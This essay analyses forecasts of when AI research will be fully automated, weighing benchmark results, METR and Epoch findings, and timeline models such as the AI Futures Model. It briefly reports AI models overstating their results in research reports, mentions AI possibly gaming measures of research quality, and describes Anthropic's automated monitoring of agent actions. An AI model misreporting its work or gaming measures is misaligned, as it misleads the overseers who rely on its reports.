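Models do much worse in tests where they work without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

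In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Two questions and one invention are limited evidence for a general claim, but METR found something similar in November. Its older tasks had become too easy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the longest that METR could measure without new tasks. METR therefore added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

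Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on tasks where a program could check the answer, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

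Work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for models than benchmarks are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the implied horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is still large.

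### How both sets of findings can be true

Suppose a researcher's project takes five days: half a day to choose the question and judge the result, and the rest for coding, running and debugging. If AI does the coding, running and debugging almost instantly, the researcher finishes ten projects in the time that one used to take, an uplift of 10. But the AI would finish no projects alone, because it can't do the remaining half-day's work. Losing the AI would cut output by 90% and losing the researcher by 100%, so this work has not even reached adequacy.

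METR measured the combined output of people and AI at Anthropic, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. measured what AI could do without anyone correcting its course. The results are compatible, because research can go twice as fast with AI and still depend heavily on people.

The two projects also compared AI with different human work. Epoch AI used a human method that had already proved successful, and most human ideas do worse than that. In an AI safety project at Anthropic, described by gentic.news, agents closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents' work took 800 hours of computing and cost about $18,000. Both projects had a numerical target, so having one does not guarantee success or failure. An agent may find it much easier to beat a week's work by two people than to match one of the best recent ideas in the field.

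AI companies also have advantages that outside testers lack. Their researchers use stronger models before they are released, and Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by Peter Wildeford that the companies run their AI with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Agents that fail with a budget of thousands of dollars might sometimes succeed with millions. But more attempts help only if somebody can recognise the good result, and METR's staff found no useful design among those they received.

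### What people still do

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company can relieve it by having AI review code too, but then people have to decide how much to trust its reviews.

Anthropic already relies on software for most of the supervision of its agents. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and only the 50 or so most serious went to a person.

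People at Anthropic also still decide which problems matter and when to give up on an approach. AI is improving at a narrower version of this skill. gentic.news reports a test on real research sessions in which the best model's proposed next step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Choosing the next step in a session is easier to learn than choosing a year's research, because the result is often known within hours. A company whose researchers choose a next step 1,000 times a day collects hundreds of thousands of examples a year. It may start only a few dozen large projects in that time, and it never finds out how the projects it rejected would have gone.

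## How forecasts of fully automated AI research treat the last part

AI led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters can extrapolate from those two figures to dates for full automation that are ten years apart, because neither figure contains information about the last part of the work.

Full automation again means that a leading AI company would slow down by less than 25% if it lost all its technical staff. Many forecasters predict dates for other milestones. Cotra, who proposed this definition, warns that when somebody expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the predicted time until it arrives.

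### Three endings for the same two figures

The simplest forecast assumes the AI-led share is exactly 1% in February and exactly 26% in August, and extends a straight line through those two points. On that line, the share grows by about 4.2 percentage points a month and reaches 100% around February 2028.

On a logistic curve through the same points, the log-odds rise from −4.6 to −1.0, about 0.59 a month. This curve finishes sooner because it is still speeding up at 26%.

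A third forecaster might expect progress on the last tenth to resemble progress on reading handwritten addresses, where the share that machines couldn't read halved about every three years. This forecaster would follow the logistic curve to 90% and then halve the remaining share at that rate.

| Assumption | 90% AI-led | 99% AI-led |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | November 2027 | around February 2028 |
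| Logistic curve | February 2027 | June 2027 |
| Logistic curve to 90%, then a halving every three years | February 2027 | early 2037 |

The first two forecasts, the straight line and the logistic curve, reach 43% and 79% by December 2026, so Anthropic's next figure could rule out at least one of them. But the second and third forecasts are identical until February 2027, so no earlier figure can distinguish between them.

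The logistic dates also depend on the February share, which Anthropic has not published. If that share was 0.1% instead of 1%, the logistic curve reaches 99% in February 2027 instead of June, while the straight-line date moves by only about three weeks.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that AI progress will stall on an S-shaped curve, because its trends show no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, because an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one until it nears the halfway point.

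None of these curves covers fully autonomous work. Its share was still zero in August, so there is no trend to extend, and a forecaster has to assume how far the top level is from the one below. In the bell-curve model of Anthropic's automation levels, the average task rose by about 0.9 of a level in six months. If the levels are equally far apart and tasks keep rising at that pace, 90% of them will be fully autonomous around October 2027. If the gap between the top two levels is three times as wide as the others, the date moves to late 2028.

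Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date is close to the one from the logistic curve, but the end-of-year date depends on an assumption about a level of automation that none of the work had reached.

### How the AI Futures Model works

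The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a more detailed forecast that simulates how automation and AI progress speed each other up. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company can raise effective compute by buying chips or finding better methods. The simulation has three stages.

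The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate of how much effective compute this takes comes from extending METR's time horizons to a length guessed to be enough.

In the second stage, the company can write experiments very quickly but still has to choose which ones to run and learn from the results, which takes research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. This stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when coding is finished, if its taste improves quickly, and if the company has enough computing power to make use of the extra coding.

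In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, but the AI's research taste also improves, so it gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. In some simulations, AI goes from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades.

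Feedback begins well before the third stage, because partial automation speeds up progress and faster progress brings more automation.

In the August 2026 version of the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%. The curve therefore reaches 100% on a definite date, whereas a curve with a ceiling of 100% would never reach it. The model's developers chose the higher ceiling because they think it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks.

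That is reasonable, but the forecast depends on the height of the ceiling. At the speed of the logistic curve for Anthropic's work, the rise from 90% to 100% would take about two months with a ceiling of 105%, four months with 101% and eight months with 100.1%. Below 30%, curves with these ceilings and the same midpoint and speed differ by less than two percentage points, so a forecaster can hardly tell from early data which ceiling to use.

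### A year of changing dates

The project's forecasts have moved by years in both directions. The December 2025 model put the automated coder's arrival three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the authors had become less optimistic about how much partial automation speeds up research. The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives the median forecasts of two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

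| Forecast for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Part of the April change came from new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also changed his assumption about the end point, cutting the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

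In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method. It starts from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers write software with AI, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

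In this method, the forecast date depends little on the uplift chosen as the endpoint. Raising the endpoint from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 adds nearly a year. Because the method assumes exponential growth, it counts the last coding tasks as a few more doublings and leaves out the possibility that progress slows near the end.

Lifland's full forecast gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would exist before October 2070.

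METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which implies that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

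They compared several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

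These methods are less independent than they look, since nearly all of them use information from inside one company. The last one needs particular caution because it keeps runs that the model had given a very low probability and forecasts from them. If the model failed to predict METR's result because its structure is wrong, its fastest runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

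At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so this would not have surprised him.

The authors' milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, may also come before full automation. In November they described it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. That is close to what Cotra calls parity, which is a lower threshold than full automation.

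In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very large differences in the date.

### If judgment improves more slowly

The November model treats research taste as a single skill, but Ron Bodkin's LessWrong post *AI Takeoff* (2026) divides it in two. Researchers try ideas in small experiments, then run the best one at full scale. Bodkin calls the share of the gain that survives at full scale "transfer". The company can measure it by training the large model, so AI can learn to predict it. The second part, "validity", is how well the measured gains match what the company wants, such as a model that is inventive or useful outside tests. Validity is hard to measure, and an AI that learns to score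 well may only be gaming the measure.

In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a bell curve, an AI that starts level with the average researcher would reach roughly the top one in 700 after such a year. Bodkin keeps this rate for transfer but assumes validity improves by only half a standard deviation, which would take the same AI to about the top 31%.

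In the model, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 with the slower rate and in June 2027 with the faster rate for both skills. Changing this one assumption about the part of research that is hard to check moves the forecast by 20 months.

Bodkin assumed the half of a standard deviation rather than measuring it, but there is some evidence for a gap of this kind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

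If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, a factor of 20 takes about 19 months, and a further factor of two or three takes another four to seven. AI's ability to do ordinary work at an AI company would then be about two years behind its ability to do easily checked work.

A constant lag is less serious than the lag in Bodkin's model, where validity falls further behind transfer every year. Redwood Research did not see the gap between METR's tasks and company work growing quickly, which fits a constant lag better. But tasks at AI companies are mostly shorter and better defined than choosing a research programme, so they may not require the skill Bodkin has in mind.

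### From 20% to 100%

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, asked how long the last part would take for cognitive work in general. He measured from the point when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it can readily do 100%. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a task counts once AI is clever enough to do it, whether or not any company has adapted AI to the job.

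Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes four years. If growth doubles its pace halfway through because AI has begun to help with research, it takes three years, about the same as in Davidson's simulation.

The factor of 10,000 is a guess about the difficulty curve. Davidson had to infer it from indirect evidence because forecasters cannot measure it before AI has done the remaining tasks. With steady tenfold growth each year, a factor of 100 would take two years and a factor of a million would take six.

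With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AI that could do all of this work in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the actual growth in computing power and improvement in methods, both of which were faster than Davidson expected. The predicted date moved by about ten years even though no one had learned much about how hard the last tasks are.

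### When AI research speeds itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what happens once AI does all the research on its own software, with a fixed number of chips. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

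| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 times as long | 17 months |
| 1 | equally long | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 15.5 years |

Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. They also considered two things that could slow progress, the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power that experiments need, and thought AI researchers might find ways around both.

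This calculation starts after full automation. Before then, people still do part of the work, which slows the rest and weakens the feedback. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to take over research soon without expecting runaway progress afterwards.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes this distinction and divides the feedback into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but only slightly changed his view of the second, where computing power may still be a bottleneck. He thinks the third is a bit stronger than he had thought before. He now expects full automation sooner, but thinks runaway progress "could still go either way".

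Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the current acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a discussion between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation, presumably of all work, is 2040.

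### Why the end could still be slow

A company has a limited number of chips for experiments, however many AI researchers it has. In the extreme form of the argument that this limits progress, extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows faster too. METR's findings count against that form, because Anthropic's progress doubled while the growth of its training compute did not speed up. But Davidson points out that the findings don't test a milder form, in which computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. If the cap were four times today's pace, work that would now take six years would still take at least 18 months. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them until they had larger computers.

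Companies can partly avoid this limit by choosing better experiments. Lifland argued in December 2025 that they could also move to research that needs more labour and less computing power. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Some goals are an obstacle because nobody can measure them, and more chips would not help. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the "interstitial tasks", his term for the essential work between those tasks that is hard to formalise. He expects no sudden change even when AI does every specified task, and offers software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their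 customers are.

Work between tasks may disappear when AI can do a whole chain of steps and a person checks only the final result, as in Demirer and colleagues' model. In AI research, it is unclear whether anybody can do that final check. In August, Brendan Halstead, another AI Futures author, cited preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 had matched expert humans in research taste. But those tests used questions with checkable answers, so they don't show whether AI can judge research when no such answer exists.

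Narayanan also doubts that more productive researchers will mean faster progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all consult similar AI models may end up with similar ideas. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved faster on benchmarks is evidence against this view for AI research in the short run, but it can't show whether the company is using up a narrow set of ideas.

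The third obstacle is real-world data. Bodkin quotes Tom Reed, who argues that outside coding, companies will get most of the data they need for superintelligence only by deploying AI throughout the economy. Faster thinking can't shorten a year of experience in hospitals or factories. This is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will outperform every kind of expert by 2028 than to doubt that AI research will be automated, because an AI company produces data on its own research in-house.

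Experts had already disagreed about most of these points at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some participants expected automation to bring rapidly accelerating progress, and others expected bottlenecks to keep progress modest. In its report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), CSET traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. It warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side could interpret the same data as support for its own view.

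METR's report is a partial exception. Many people changed their forecasts within days of its release, mostly because it showed that progress was already further along than they had assumed. But all of its figures are consistent with the last part being slow.

### Every task or every job

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, their median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

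An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap may mean that respondents imagined something in a job that no list of tasks includes, such as taking responsibility or deciding what needs doing, which would resemble Narayanan's view. It may also mean that they had not thought much about either question. The AI Futures Project notes that the answers changed greatly when the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year instead of the year by which it would have a given chance.

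These forecasts are old. The researchers answered in 2023, when no AI led any measurable share of a company's research, and they had not seen what AI could do in mathematics by 2026 or that year's coding agents. The gap between their answers to the two questions is still a useful warning, because it is larger than the gap between most of the rival forecasts made since.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

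Several of these forecasts describe what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. The AI Futures authors have stated this condition since August, and they urge companies and governments to pause or slow development instead.

| Forecast | Milestone and date | Assumption about a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
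| Bodkin | AI better than top experts, February 2029 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a superhuman AI researcher, probably by the end of 2028 | Nobody does anything to slow down |
| Todd | Plausibly near full automation, end of 2027 | Not stated, but extends the current trend |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil | AI better than any expert before 2029, over 50% and about 20% | Not stated in Patel's summary |
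| 2023 survey | Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

The condition makes the forecasts harder to test. If companies agree to slow down and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2030, no one will know for certain whether the forecast of 2027 was wrong. The self-driving car forecasts of the 2010s were easier to test because they failed while companies were trying as hard as they could to meet them.

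A deliberate slowdown could also be mistaken for a last-mile problem. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies coordinate to limit the pace of development. If the AI-led share levels off at 80% in 2027, forecasters will need to know how much effort Anthropic was still putting into automation before they can conclude that the last fifth is hard to automate.
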